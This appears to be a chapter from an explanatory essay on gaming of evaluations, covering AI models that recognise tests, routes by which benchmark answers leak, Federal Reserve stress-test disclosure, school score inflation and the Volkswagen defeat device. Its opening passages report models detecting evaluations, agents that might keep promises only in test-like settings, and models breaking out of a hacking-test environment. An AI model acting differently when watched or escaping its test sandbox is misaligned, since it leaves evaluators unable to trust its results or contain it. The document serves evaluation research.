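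A new seed doesn't remove the signs that a simulated market is a test, because they come from the program that generates it. If the agent keeps its promises in simulated markets and breaks them in real ones, fresh days will accurately measure only how it behaves on days that look like a test. This can happen without the developer intending it, if training rewarded good behaviour mainly in settings with those signs.

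In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts of both kinds from 61 sources. A model's score is the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more likely to be a test than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and a human comparison group scored 0.92. Both recognised tests more easily in transcripts of an agent carrying out a task than in ordinary chats.

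A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted. In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be being tested in about 13% of the transcripts from one set of automated safety tests. That figure excludes any cases where the model noticed but didn't mention it.

*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) describes agents that scored almost perfectly on ARC-AGI-3's public games. The researchers hid the names of the benchmark and the games, but they warn that a model could still recognise a game from how it looks or responds. Two of the models were also released after the games became public. The researchers therefore treat the result as evidence about the public games only.

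Evaluators can avoid an artificial style by building tests from real usage. In December 2025 OpenAI described tests made from ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI deletes the old model's last reply, has a new model write a replacement, and checks the replacement for bad behaviour. OpenAI found that models identified these conversations as tests much less often than they did with its older, purpose-written tests.

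This method also brings the test distribution closer to the target distribution, so a developer who tunes a model to such conversations is mostly fitting it to its job. Arena's prompts also come from real people, though perhaps not from typical users. But recorded conversations contain few examples of rare dangers, raise privacy concerns, and are hard to replay when the model's actions would have changed what happened next. For example, a marketplace evaluator can replay yesterday's messages to a new trading agent, but can't find out how yesterday's sellers would have answered a different offer.

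### Five ways for answers to leak

A private test set is the most common defence against leaks, but Angulo and colleagues argue that it closes only one of five routes:

- **Direct:** the training data contain the item itself, perhaps reworded or translated. A private set prevents this.
- **Derivative:** the training data contain the material from which somebody wrote the item. A secret test on rare diseases is open to this if its authors took the questions from published case reports.
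- **Temporal:** the answer became known before the model's training ended. A question may ask the model to predict from old evidence which gene causes a disease, when the model has already read about the discovery.
- **Distributional:** the items are new, but the model has learned their pattern.
- **Acquired:** the system finds the answer during the test, for example in a file that the evaluator forgot to remove or on the web.

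The claim about private sets seems slightly too strong, because a system can't find a set on the web if nobody has put it there. But it could still find the source material, or an answer left in the test environment. Isolating that environment may not be enough. In a July 2026 incident that Angulo and colleagues discuss, models taking a test of hacking skills broke out of their test environment. OpenAI's first account and a later independent investigation differ on whether the breach reached an answer key.

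An evaluator can narrow several routes at once, as ARC Prize does. Its games don't depend on published documents or later discoveries, so the second and third routes hardly matter. The hidden games differ from the public ones, which narrows the fourth. ARC Prize keeps web search off for the models it tests, because a search could also leak the semi-private tasks to the web.

Luo and Peng (2026), in *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, measured how much the fifth route can affect a score. They gave three language models questions about Wikipedia articles and let them look up material. For each question, one version of a source contained the correct answer and another version contained a wrong answer of the same kind. The models scored 19 to 26 points higher with the correct answer, so they were copying what they found at least some of the time. Part of the difference may come from the wrong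 answers misleading them.

Access to the answers also hid a real difference between two Qwen models. The larger model led the smaller by 5 points without access, but they were practically level with it. These were fairly small, older models, and the researchers planted the answers themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary tests.

Angulo and colleagues had two outside coders read 41 documents, including companies' descriptions of their models, benchmark papers and third-party evaluations, to find out what evaluators report about the five routes. For each document, the coders chose one test and recorded whether the text covered each of eight topics: the five routes, results for subgroups, the effort spent getting the best performance from the model, and whether outsiders could generate new items.

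The coders often disagreed. Angulo and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On the 29 documents in the main comparison, kappa ranged from 0.00 to 0.35 across the eight matters, with a median of 0.21. When one coder judged some documents a second time, the two sets of answers had a kappa of 0.84.

Some of the low values have a harmless cause. Hardly any document discussed the derivative or distributional routes, so both coders nearly always recorded "absent". Two people who each recorded "absent" for a random 90% of documents would agree on 82% of them by chance, which leaves little room to do better. But rarity doesn't explain the disagreement about the acquired route. In ten of the eighteen disagreements that remained after a clarification, the coders differed on whether the route applied to the test.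 They also chose the same test in only 25 of the 35 documents that both coded, so they were sometimes judging different things.

The exact percentages in the audit are therefore uncertain, but its main finding doesn't depend on them. After an adjudicator settled the disputes, 38 documents remained. Only 5% of them fully reported what the evaluator had done about direct leaks, and 8% did so for the distributional route. None covered all five routes. Angulo and colleagues propose publishing a short form with every score, and they allow evaluators to answer "unknown". For a commercial model, that will often be the only honest answer about the training data, but evaluators can check the last two routes themselves by changing the items and reading the records of each run.

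## Bank stress tests: a test made public step by step

The US Federal Reserve tests the country's largest banks every year by estimating how much each would lose in a severe recession. It used to tell the banks the details of the hypothetical recession but not the equations it used to estimate their losses. On 30 September 2026, its Board of Governors adopted rules that open both to public comment. The banks' trade associations had sued for this. Michael Barr, the only governor to vote against the rules, expects banks to use the information to look safer than they are.

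In this test the bank is the developer, and the system under test is its balance sheet, the record of what it owns and owes. The result helps set how much capital the bank must hold. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before anyone else loses, and the bank can't pay out the required amount as dividends.

### One scenario for every bank

The first US test took place during the financial crisis, when investors didn't know which banks were sound. Barr (2025), in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing*, recalls that in 2009 supervisors tested 19 institutions and told ten of them to raise $75 billion in total. Nine of the ten raised the money privately within six months. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made the tests annual.

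The item is the year's scenario, which gives quarter-by-quarter paths for 28 economic variables. In the 2026 scenario, unemployment rises to 10%, house prices fall by about 30% and commercial property prices fall by 39%, according to RegReport's *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests* (2026). Banks with large trading businesses also face a "global market shock", a sudden jump in thousands of prices and interest rates.

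The generator consists of a written framework and a macroeconomic model. The framework has guides for how far the main variables should move, and the model fills in variables that have no guide, such as GDP and inflation.

The scoring rule is a set of 21 loss and income models, described in the Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025). They combine the scenario with each bank's own data and project its capital ratio, which is its best-quality capital divided by its assets, with riskier assets counting for more. The projection covers nine quarters. The bank's "stress capital buffer", an amount it must hold on top of the basic minimum, is then

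buffer = starting ratio − lowest projected ratio + a year of planned dividends

with a floor of 2.5%. Suppose a bank starts at 12%, falls to 9.3% in the scenario and plans dividends worth 0.5%. Its buffer is 3.2%. If it can get the lowest projected ratio up to 10%, the buffer drops to the floor. On $500 billion of risk-weighted assets, that frees $3.5 billion, whether or not the bank has become any safer.

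The marketplace evaluator could draw 2,050 independent days to measure a trading agent. The Federal Reserve bases the buffer on a single recession, so a bank that is strong against that one may look much better than it is. Nobody has a good record of the target distribution either. The guides for foreign economies come from one event, the crisis of 2007 to 2009, because the Board found no other recent global recession with financial causes. Under Barr, who ran bank supervision from 2022, the Federal Reserve tried extra scenarios, including one that combined inflation with stagnation, but these didn't affect any bank's buffer.

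### From partial to full disclosure

The banks always had some information about the test. The Federal Reserve published each scenario by 15 February, and from 2013 it also published its framework for designing them. In 2019 it added a formula for house prices and began to describe the structure of its loss models, listing the most important variables. It phased in any important change to a model over two years. It did not publish the full equations and their coefficients, so a bank could tell that unemployment affected its credit-card losses but couldn't calculate by how much.

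In 2020 the Federal Reserve tied the buffer to the test result, which made those equations more valuable to the banks. On 23 December 2024 the Board announced it would seek comment on its models and scenarios. The trade associations sued that month. According to Mondaq's *Federal Reserve requests comment on proposal to enhance the transparency and accountability*, they argued that the opaque framework violated the Administrative Procedure Act, the law on how US agencies make rules. Barr says the Board acted both in anticipation of the lawsuit and in response to it.

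The Board followed with detailed proposals on 24 October 2025. It released them with the models' equations, variables and coefficients, the assumptions behind the models and the alternatives it had considered. It also released a draft of the 2026 scenario and guides for seven more variables. The vote was 6 to 1, with Barr against.

On 4 February 2026 the Board finalized the 2026 scenario with few changes from the draft. It also froze every bank's buffer until 2027. The Federal Reserve (2026) explained that it could then calculate new buffers from models that took account of public comments. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, Barr (2026) objected that the freeze left buffers at outdated levels, and saw it as the stagnation he had predicted would result from putting the models out for comment.

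The Board approved the final rules on 30 September, again by 6 votes to 1. 鲍's *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, a report on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes them as broadly the same as the proposals. The Board must now invite comment every year on the scenarios and on any important change to the models. From 2028, it will also base each bank's buffer on the average of its two latest results, if the bank took the test in both years. The Board expects the reforms to halve the yearly swings in required capital without materially changing its overall level.

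### Which comes first, the balance sheet or the scenario

Until 2025, the timing of the test prevented banks from adjusting their balance sheets to suit the scenario. The Federal Reserve used each bank's balance sheet as it stood on 31 December and published the scenario some weeks later, on 5 February in 2025. If the scenario included a collapse in commercial property, a bank that learned of it in February could no longer sell its office loans in time to affect its result. Freezing the balance sheet before publishing the scenario works for a bank as freezing does for a trading agent.

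A public comment period takes months, so the draft scenario has to come out earlier. If the balance-sheet date had stayed at 31 December, banks would have seen the draft every October and had the rest of the year to prepare. The Board therefore proposed to move the date to 30 September. Aiken, Williams and colleagues (2025) mention in a footnote to their memo to the Board, *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability*, that this would also fix the balance sheets before the draft appeared.

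| | Before | 2026 test | New calendar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance sheet fixed | 31 December | 31 December 2025 | 30 September |
| Draft scenario published | No draft | 24 October 2025 | About 15 October |
| Final scenario published | By 15 February | 4 February 2026 | By 15 February |
| Full loss models published | Never | 24 October 2025 | By 15 May |
| Results published | June | June 2026 | By 30 June |

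The dates in the last column come from the 2025 proposals. They keep the old order, with about two weeks between the balance-sheet date and the draft.

The 2026 test broke that order, because the draft scenario and the full models came out 68 days before the balance-sheet date, which was still 31 December. The Board didn't vote to freeze the buffers until February, so a bank that didn't foresee the freeze had a strong reason to prepare during those 68 days.

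Even the new calendar protects only the scenario. The loss models mostly carry over from one year to the next, so a bank preparing for 30 September can work with the equations published in May. The Board can change the models after that, but it has to ask for comments first if the change is material. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2025), the proposal counts a change as material if it would move any one bank's projected capital ratio by at least 0.2 percentage points, or the average by at least 0.1. The Board can make smaller changes without consulting anyone, though it has to identify them when it publishes that year's documentation.

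### Forecasting the next recession

The guides also let a bank forecast much of the scenario before publication. The framework raises unemployment by 3 to 5 percentage points, or to 10% if that is higher. If unemployment starts below 5%, even a 5-point rise would leave it under 10%, so the peak will be 10%.

The guide for share prices is a formula. If Δ is the percentage change in share prices over the previous year, then after a year of rising prices

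fall = 50% + min(10%, Δ/2)

and after a year of falling prices the second term is subtracted, using the size of the fall. If shares have gained 14%, the scenario will contain a fall of 57%. If they have lost 14%, it will be 43%. The formula makes the test harder after a boom, when borrowers tend to look healthier than they are.

Other guides leave the Board more choice. Commercial property prices can fall by 30% to 45%, depending on how overvalued they seem. The yield on ten-year government bonds can fall by 1 to 3 points, subject to a lower limit. A bank that specialises in office loans would still like to know how far property prices will fall in the next scenario, but under the new calendar it can't find out until it can no longer change the balance sheet being tested.

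Banks can try to change the test during the comment period, when each already knows exactly what it held on 30 September and which parts of the draft would hurt it most. There was little sign that this worked in the first round. The scenario's fall in commercial property prices changed from 40% in the draft to 39% in the final version, and its fall in house prices from 29% to about 30%, partly because the Board had newer data.

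### What Barr expects banks to do

Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, gave the Board ten objections. The most direct is that banks will move into assets whose risk the published models understate. Suppose a bank has $10 billion in loans that would lose 8% in a severe recession, according to both its own analysts and the Federal Reserve's model. It finds another kind of loan for which the model projects a 5% loss but its analysts expect 10%. If it swaps one for the other, its projected losses fall by $300 million while the losses it expects rise by $200 million. The riskier loans probably also pay more interest. The bank can do this without knowing the scenario in detail, so moving the balance-sheet date doesn't prevent it.

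Barr also expects more temporary hedges and more window dressing, meaning adjustments that make a balance sheet look safer on the day it is measured. In the late 2010s, he says, some banks hedged with contracts that would pay out in a recession like the one in the test. The contracts were cheap because investors thought such a recession extremely unlikely, and at some banks they cut projected losses by billions of dollars. But they were short-term, so in a real downturn the banks would have had to keep replacing them at rising prices and soon couldn't have afforded to. Supervisors eventually dealt with the practice.

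This is the clearest reported case of tuning to the test among US banks, and it happened when the loss models were still largely confidential. The banks needed only a rough idea of the scenario. Barr reasonably takes the case as a sign of what full disclosure would bring, but it also shows that the old secrecy didn't prevent gaming, since supervisors had to notice the hedges and object.

Barr also worries about the banking system as a whole. Large banks have to run their own stress tests alongside the official one. If a bank's capital depends on the Federal Reserve's models, it has less reason to pay for good models of its own, and in time every bank may assess risk in the same way. Barr calls this a "model monoculture". Banks might then crowd into the assets for which the official models project small losses, the danger that Leitner and Williams had seen in publishing even sample results.

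Barr also thinks that banks will use their comments to object only to models that overstate their losses, so each round of corrections may weaken the test a little. A model that the Board can't change without a public procedure may also fall behind the market. He cites as a precedent the supervisory stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two giant American mortgage companies. That test became formulaic before 2008 and missed the risks that were building up.

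Publication is also hard to reverse. The Board can't make an equation secret again once every bank has copied it, so it would have to build a different model.

Barr's own proposal would give banks less reason to game the test. He would set buffers by ordinary regulation, raise other capital requirements to make up the difference, and use the stress test to inform supervisors. The Board could then run several scenarios and keep its models confidential, and he thinks the legal case for publishing them would disappear. He admits that capital requirements would fit each bank's risks less closely.

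### The case for publishing

Hintze (2026) reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, expects publication to improve market discipline, fairness and the effectiveness of the test. In FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*, she regrets only that the Board waited until a lawsuit was inevitable. After the final vote, the Bank Policy Institute and the American Bankers Association, two of the industry's main groups, said in a joint statement that public participation had produced a better framework. They said it would improve accuracy and let banks plan their capital more carefully.

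One argument for publishing a model is accuracy, since outsiders can find its mistakes. A competing team was able to find and report a flaw in CARLA's driving score because the formula was public. A bank has less reason to report a flaw that helps it. But academics, investors and rival banks can also read the equations, and some would gladly point out that a model makes another bank look safer than it is.

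The two sides largely agree about the effect on banks' planning. Banks hold spare capital above the requirement because they can't predict how much next year's test will require, and they would need less of it if they could calculate the amount. Supporters say this would free money for lending. Barr thinks banks would have less spare capital in a real crisis and be more likely to fall below their required buffers. Both could be right, and the choice depends on how much safety the official requirement provides by itself.

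The accountability argument for publishing the test doesn't depend on whether publication makes the test better. A government agency is ordering a company to hold billions of dollars based on a calculation, and the company wants to see the calculation. Someone could accept all of Barr's predictions about gaming and still think the company should see it. This argument applies to few evaluators of AI systems, because a poor benchmark score doesn't normally carry a legal penalty.

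Part of the dispute is about changes to the models, which the Board proposed along with disclosure. A more lenient model would lower capital requirements even if the Federal Reserve kept it secret. Barr calculates that the changes to the credit, market and operational risk models would have raised banks' projected capital ratios in the 2024 and 2025 tests by about 1 percentage point, worth roughly $115 billion. The Board's staff got similar figures, but they also found that a new model of banks' income would have cancelled about 0.7 points of this, leaving the average buffer only 0.23 points lower. Barr doubts that the offset will last, because the new income model relies on estimates from the banks, which now have a reason to make them more optimistic.

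### How the Board dealt with gaming

Aiken and colleagues warn that publishing the models could encourage a model monoculture and delay changes to the models while risks build up in areas where the test is mild. They weigh these drawbacks against the benefits of public confidence, better feedback, easier planning and closer scrutiny by investors, but don't estimate the size of either drawback. Barr complains that the proposal contains an admission that gaming will increase but no attempt to calculate how far it would lower capital.

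The Board did build in some defences. Its calculations assume that a bank's balance sheet stays the same size throughout the recession, so a bank can't improve its result by promising to stop lending. The Board considered separate guides for the euro area, Britain and Japan, because Japan's economy had shrunk more than the others in the 2007–2009 crisis. It chose a common guide because banks might otherwise have shifted loans to whichever region had the mildest recession in the test. The actual scenario can still treat the three regions differently within set limits.

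For the market shock, the Board proposed to test the trading positions a bank held on a date chosen from a past one-year period. For the 2026 test, the date could have been any day from 1 October 2024 to 30 September 2025. A bank would learn the date only after it had passed, so it would have to look safe on most days, and hedges held for a few days at the end of a quarter would be of little use. Withholding the date until it has passed is the best protection in the package against window dressing, though it covers only trading positions and not ordinary loans.

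The final rules go further by applying two market shocks a year and counting the larger loss. The proposal had mentioned multiple shocks only as an option. Suppose a bank would lose $4 billion in one shock and $3 billion in the other, and buys a hedge that cuts only the first loss, by $3 billion. Its counted loss falls by just $1 billion, because the second loss is now the larger one, whereas it would fall by $3 billion if the test used only the first shock.

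Averaging two years' results does not reduce the total benefit of gaming the test. A trick that lowers one year's losses by 1 percentage point takes half a point off the buffer in each of two years, instead of a full point in one.

### Evidence from earlier tests

*Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?* (2015), by Paul Glasserman and Gowtham Tangirala, compared the published results of successive rounds long before the Board opened the test. For banks that took part in both 2013 and 2014, the projected losses were almost perfectly correlated. Anyone with the 2013 results could have made a good guess at which banks would have the largest projected losses in 2014, without seeing the Board's equations. The correlations between two scenarios in the 2014 test, one harsher than the other, were also surprisingly high.

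Some of this correlation is expected, because large banks lose more dollars than small ones in any recession and loan portfolios change slowly. But if two scenarios rank the banks in nearly the same way, the second adds little information, and Glasserman and Tangirala recommended more varied scenarios. The finding weakens both sides' claims about secrecy. Keeping the equations confidential hadn't made the results hard to predict, and the banks' complaint about unpredictability can't have been about the broad pattern of losses. A bank may still care a great deal about the last half-point of its buffer, which can't be predicted from a high correlation across banks.

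Cornett, Minnick and colleagues compared tested with untested banks in *An Examination of Bank Behavior around Federal Reserve Stress Tests* (2020) to find out whether banks temporarily improve their balance sheets for the test. In the quarter whose figures the Federal Reserve uses, tested banks raised their capital ratios more than the others did, and afterwards they reversed the increase. This looks like preparation for the test, although the tested banks are much larger and might have their own seasonal habits. They could prepare in this way knowing only the date, without seeing the scenario or the models. The new calendar moves that date to 30 September but leaves it just as predictable.

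The third study is about Europe, where banks project their losses with their own models, under rules and checks from the supervisors. A bank's projected losses can change between tests because the scenario is different, because the bank holds different loans, or because it has altered its model. In *Modeling Your Stress Away* (2018), Friederike Niepmann and Viktors Stebunovs separated these causes statistically for the European tests of 2014 and 2016 and found that changes to the models had lowered projected losses. The title suggests that banks changed their models for that purpose, though some of the changes may have been real improvements.

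In the US test the Federal Reserve runs the models, so a bank can't soften them directly. The European result is more relevant to Barr's complaint about the new income model, which will rely on the banks' own estimates, and to his fear that comments will gradually weaken the official models.

### What the 2026 results can't settle

The June 2026 results would fit Barr's predictions. *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the banks' total capital fell by less than in any test since the 2020 reform. These banks had seen the draft scenario and the models before their balance sheets were fixed. But the fall may also have been smaller because the scenario was easier, as Barr himself had described it as mild by past standards, or because the banks were in better shape, and the total doesn't show which explanation is right.

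Nobody has yet observed banks under the complete new rules, which are two months old. The buffers stay frozen until 2027, and averaging starts the year after. Before the next recession, researchers could check whether banks' holdings on 30 September differ from their average over the quarter, or whether banks are buying more of the assets on which the official models predict smaller losses than the banks' own models do. The smallest banks in the programme generally take the test only every other year, so researchers could also compare the same bank in years with and without a test. None of these checks would show whether the projected losses are right. That would require a severe recession, which would provide only one observation.

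## School examinations and vehicle emissions tests

Researchers can check the results of a school exam by giving pupils a second one, and those of an emissions test by driving the car outside the laboratory, but they can't stage a recession to check a bank's stress test. The evidence on how people prepare for a test they know is therefore much better for schools and carmakers than for banks. In American state schools, the exam questions were new and secret but followed a pattern that recurred from year to year. In Europe's emissions test for cars, the regulations gave the required speed for every second, so carmakers knew the test in advance.

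### A second test for the same pupils

Score inflation is a rise in test scores that exceeds the rise in what pupils know about the subject. Researchers usually look for it with an audit test, a second test of the same subject that nobody has prepared for.

In *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991) studied a large, poor city district that had changed its official test after 1986. In 1990 they gave the old test to 840 third-grade pupils. The district reported scores as grade equivalents, so a score of 4.3 is typical of a pupil three months into fourth grade.

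| Mathematics, typical school | Grade equivalent |
|---|---|
| Old test, 1986 | 4.25 |
| New test, 1987 | 3.7 |
| New test, 1990 | 4.3 |
| Old test, given again in 1990 | 3.8 |

The district's own results dipped and then recovered. On the old test, however, pupils were about four months behind those of 1986. After an adjustment for the newer test's harder national norms, the typical school scored six months lower on the old test than on the official one, and one school scored more than three years lower.

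Pupils may try less hard on a test that doesn't count. To check for this, Koretz and colleagues gave another group a parallel form of the official test, with different questions of the same kind. These pupils scored 4.9 in mathematics on the official form and 4.8 on the parallel one. A third group took a test covering the same content in other formats, including open-ended questions and multiple-choice questions with several right answers. They scored seven months lower in mathematics than on the official test, even after the researchers adjusted for the harder formats using results from two other districts.

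New questions alone would therefore not have revealed the inflation. The pupils had learned something that carried over to new questions of the same kind but not to a different test of the same mathematics. The parallel form also makes lack of effort an unlikely explanation, although the pupils took it a few weeks later and the extra practice could have hidden a small loss of effort.

The evidence for reading was weaker. Scores were three months lower in the unfamiliar format, but the median pupil who took both the old and new tests got the same grade equivalent on each. *Source of Lake Wobegon*, a critique of this research, calls the evidence for score inflation thin and objects that one of the main studies comes from an unidentified district using unidentified tests. Koretz and colleagues had promised the district confidentiality, and another district had withdrawn for fear of being identified.

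Later researchers have used the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that carries few consequences for schools. The largest comparison so far, *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026), matched 628 two-year trends on state tests, from 2009 to 2019 and from 2022 to 2024, with NAEP trends for the same state, subject and grade. State scores rose by about 0.05 standard deviations more than NAEP scores every two years, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 52nd. The difference would add up over a decade if the state kept the same test.

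The two kinds of trend still had an estimated correlation of 0.74 to 0.83, so state tests record much of the real progress. The remaining difference may come from teaching to the test, but Reardon and colleagues also list differences in content, selective testing of pupils and cheating as possible explanations. Comparing trends can't tell these explanations apart.

### Secret questions with a familiar pattern

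A state's mathematics standards list far more than one exam can cover. If the exam keeps testing the same standards, teachers can work out the test distribution from old papers without seeing any new questions. Jennings and Bearak (2014), in *Teaching to the Test in the NCLB Era*, examined item-level results from the mathematics and English tests of three states. Each state's tests regularly emphasised some standards and left out others, and a small number of standards typically accounted for a large share of the points. Pupils did better on items testing standards that had carried a larger share of the points in earlier years.

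Lazear's model predicts this if pupils and teachers can tell which topics are unlikely to appear. Suppose a test covers only half of the standards, and pupils have mastered 60% of each half. Teachers then move lessons to the tested half, where mastery rises to 75%, while in the other half it falls to 50%. The score rises by 15 points, but mastery of all the standards rises by only 2.5 points.

Jennings and Bearak's result fits this account but doesn't prove it. A standard that appears every year may be one that teachers would emphasise anyway, because later lessons depend on it. Comparing the same standard before and after the state began to test it regularly would give stronger evidence.

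Patterns within a standard can be just as useful. In *The roots of score inflation* (2013), Holcombe, Jennings and Koretz looked for such opportunities in two states' tests. Koretz's 2008 book *Measuring Up* quotes a commercial guide to the Massachusetts exam that told pupils to learn two "popular" ratios for right-angled triangles, 3:4:5 and 5:12:13. A pupil who knows these can find the third side of many exam triangles without understanding Pythagoras's theorem, but could not do so for a triangle with short sides of 4 and 6.

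Koretz and Béguin (2010) proposed putting audit items into the official exam, because separate audit tests are often unavailable and pupils may not take them seriously. In a "self-monitoring assessment", most items follow the usual pattern, while a few audit items test the same knowledge without the familiar features. Pupils answer both kinds in one sitting, so a difference in effort is less likely to distort the comparison. Audit items may be harder in themselves, so the evaluator has to check whether the gap in scores is larger in schools under more pressure or grows over time, not just whether one exists.

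*Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* (2016) reports the first three trials, in mathematics tests for three grades where earlier research had found inflation. The audit items worked as expected in many of the analyses, despite severe biases that made inflation harder to detect. The approach needs a steady supply of unfamiliar questions, because an audit item that is repeated every year becomes predictable.

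### Exams that publish their questions

Some examiners publish every question and want candidates to learn them all. Applicants for US citizenship can study all 128 questions and answers in the current civics test. An officer asks up to 20 of them, and an applicant must answer 12 correctly to pass. Someone who knows 40% of the answers will pass roughly one time in twenty, while someone who knows 80% will almost always pass. The sample of questions therefore measures knowledge of the list fairly well, and the list covers what the government has decided new citizens should know.

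By contrast, the organisers of Britain's driving theory test stopped publishing the live questions in 2012 because they wanted learners to understand the rules of the road instead of memorising answers. No list of questions can cover every situation a learner will meet on the road.

Medical exams are an intermediate case, because doctors need to remember many facts but also have to reason about patients who don't match an exam question. The Charité in Berlin, one of Europe's largest medical schools, used to collect the papers after each exam. From autumn 2017 it let students take them home and published the answers. *Feedback, fairness, and validity (2022)* compares students' results on the same questions before and after this change.

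| Reused questions | Change in share of correct answers since first use |
|---|---|
| Not disclosed | −0.01 |
| Disclosed | +0.11 |

This is unusually direct evidence about knowledge of items, because the questions that the school reused without disclosing them serve as a control group. The comparison is imperfect because the disclosed questions had also appeared more recently, and students might have remembered some of them even without the disclosure. By autumn 2019, disclosed questions made up 48% of the exam, so a gain of 11 points on each would raise the average score by about 5 points.

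The disclosed questions still separated strong students from weak ones, slightly better than the others did. The Charité's bank also held more than 20,000 questions, roughly 2,000 of them candidates for any one exam, so a student who tried to memorise the whole pool would have to learn a lot of medicine. With a smaller bank, the gain from disclosure would probably be larger.

Students at the Medical University of Vienna had collected 965 published questions for one six-week module, with the correct answers but not the wrong options. In *A successful intervention to improve conceptual knowledge of medical students*, Heber, Grasl and Volf (2023) asked 135 first-year volunteers how they had prepared. The median student had spent 80% of their study time on the question bank alone, and guessed that the chance of passing without it was 20%.

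Heber and colleagues then tested the volunteers on topics from the bank. For each topic, the students explained the underlying concept, then answered the exam question without options, then answered it as multiple choice. They were 47 percentage points less likely to get the concept right than to recall the answer. Some of that gap may arise because explaining a concept is harder than recalling an answer. But the gap was only 25.5 points on topics for which the school had also published learning objectives, held seminars and required an oral exam. The school had told students exactly which topics the oral exam would cover, but they couldn't pass it by reciting the bank.

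*Impact of reusing question banks on test integrity and student learning* (Jarrah and Itani, 2026) was more favourable to open pools. It found that exposure to a question didn't raise scores by itself, but learning from practice questions did. It also found that sharing a bank for practice didn't significantly harm the exam.

Examiners who worry about leaks can also vary the problems each student gets. Chen, West and Zilles (2018), in *How Much Randomization is Needed to Deter Collaborative Cheating on Asynchronous Exams?*, studied a course of 425 students who took computerised exams at different times, so early students could tell later ones what to expect. Students who seemed to have received such tips scored 13 points higher when everyone got the same problem, even if the computer had changed the numbers, since students could still pass on the method. The advantage fell to 2 or 3 points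 when the computer picked from two or four different problems.

### A drive that every carmaker could rehearse

Until 2017, the EU tested new cars on the New European Driving Cycle. The car stood on rollers in a laboratory at 20 to 30 °C while a driver followed a speed trace for 19 minutes 40 seconds. The trace simulated the same city drive four times, followed by one faster section that briefly reached 120 km/h. This test item was the same for every car every year, and both the trace and the scoring rule were public.

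Some preparation for the cycle also helped drivers. The car stood still for about a quarter of the test, so a system that switched the engine off at a standstill improved the official figure. Such a system also saves fuel in traffic jams, though less for someone who mostly uses motorways. Other preparation helped only in the laboratory. To set the resistance of the rollers, testers measured how quickly the car slowed down when coasting, and a manufacturer could improve this result by fitting specially chosen tyres or taping over gaps in the bodywork.

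The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, tracked the difference between official and real fuel use in its *From Laboratory to Road* reports. The reports used records from more than a million cars, including fuel-card data and drivers' logs. The last two figures in the table come from a later ICCT study of the test that replaced the old cycle.

| Year of registration | Official test | Extra fuel used on the road |
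|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Old cycle | 8% |
| 2017 | Old cycle | 39% |
| 2018 | New cycle | 8% |
| 2022 | New cycle | 14% |

A typical 2001 car with an official figure of 5 litres per 100 kilometres actually used about 5.4 litres, while a typical 2017 car with the same official figure used almost 7.

Knowledge of the cycle can't explain this growth on its own, because carmakers knew the cycle just as well in 2001. But their incentives changed. Several countries began to tax cars by their official carbon dioxide emissions, and in 2009 the EU adopted binding targets for manufacturers, with fines for missing them. The gap grew fastest in the years that followed. Engines changed too, and some of the new fuel-saving technology worked best in gentle driving like the test's.

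The replacement, the Worldwide Harmonised Light Vehicles Test Procedure, is longer and faster and leaves less room for tricks in the preparation, but its speed trace is still fixed and public. During the changeover, some manufacturers had a reason to report high emissions. Later targets would be percentage cuts from a starting point measured on the new test, so a higher starting point would make them easier to meet. In 2018 the European Commission found that manufacturers were declaring values on average about 4.5% above what the tests had measured. Once the targets used the new test directly, the incentive reversed, and the gap between test results and emissions on the road grew again.

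The largest gap has a different cause. In 2024 the Commission published readings from fuel meters inside cars registered in 2021. Ordinary petrol and diesel cars emitted about 20% more carbon dioxide than their official figures, but plug-in hybrids emitted about three and a half times theirs. The official calculation assumed that owners would drive on electricity much more often than they did. Hiding the speed trace wouldn't have corrected that mistake about the target distribution.

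### Cars that recognised the laboratory

Manufacturers had a stronger reason to handle nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs, differently in the test than on the road. Removing them from diesel exhaust can increase fuel use, wear out parts or use up a fluid that the driver has to refill. In 2017 Germany's environment agency estimated average on-road emissions for three generations of diesel car.

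| EU standard | Laboratory limit (mg/km) | Average on the road (mg/km) |
|---|---|---|
| Euro 4 | 250 | 674 |
| Euro 5 | 180 | 906 |
| Euro 6, before on-road testing | 80 | 507 |

Between Euro 4 and Euro 5, the limit fell by 28% while emissions on the road rose by about a third.

Researchers at West Virginia University found the best-known example by driving three diesel cars on American roads with measuring equipment on board. Two of the cars, a Volkswagen Jetta and a Volkswagen Passat, had passed in the laboratory. According to their 2014 report for the ICCT, the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides on the road, and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, from another manufacturer, mostly stayed within the limit.

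In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing a "defeat device", software that reduces emissions controls outside the test. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide contained the software. According to the agency, the software in the cars sold in the US detected a test from the steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure.

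In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues (2017) reconstructed the mechanism from the engine software. The software stored curves of the distance a car would have travelled at each moment of an official test cycle. As long as the real distance stayed between an upper and a lower curve, the engine kept its cleaner settings. When the distance left that range, the software switched to the settings for normal driving.

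A random speed trace would have made those curves useless for detecting the test, but the car could still have detected it from the steering wheel, which hardly moves on rollers at any speed. Like AI models that recognise a test by its style, a car can respond to the test setting without knowing which item comes next.

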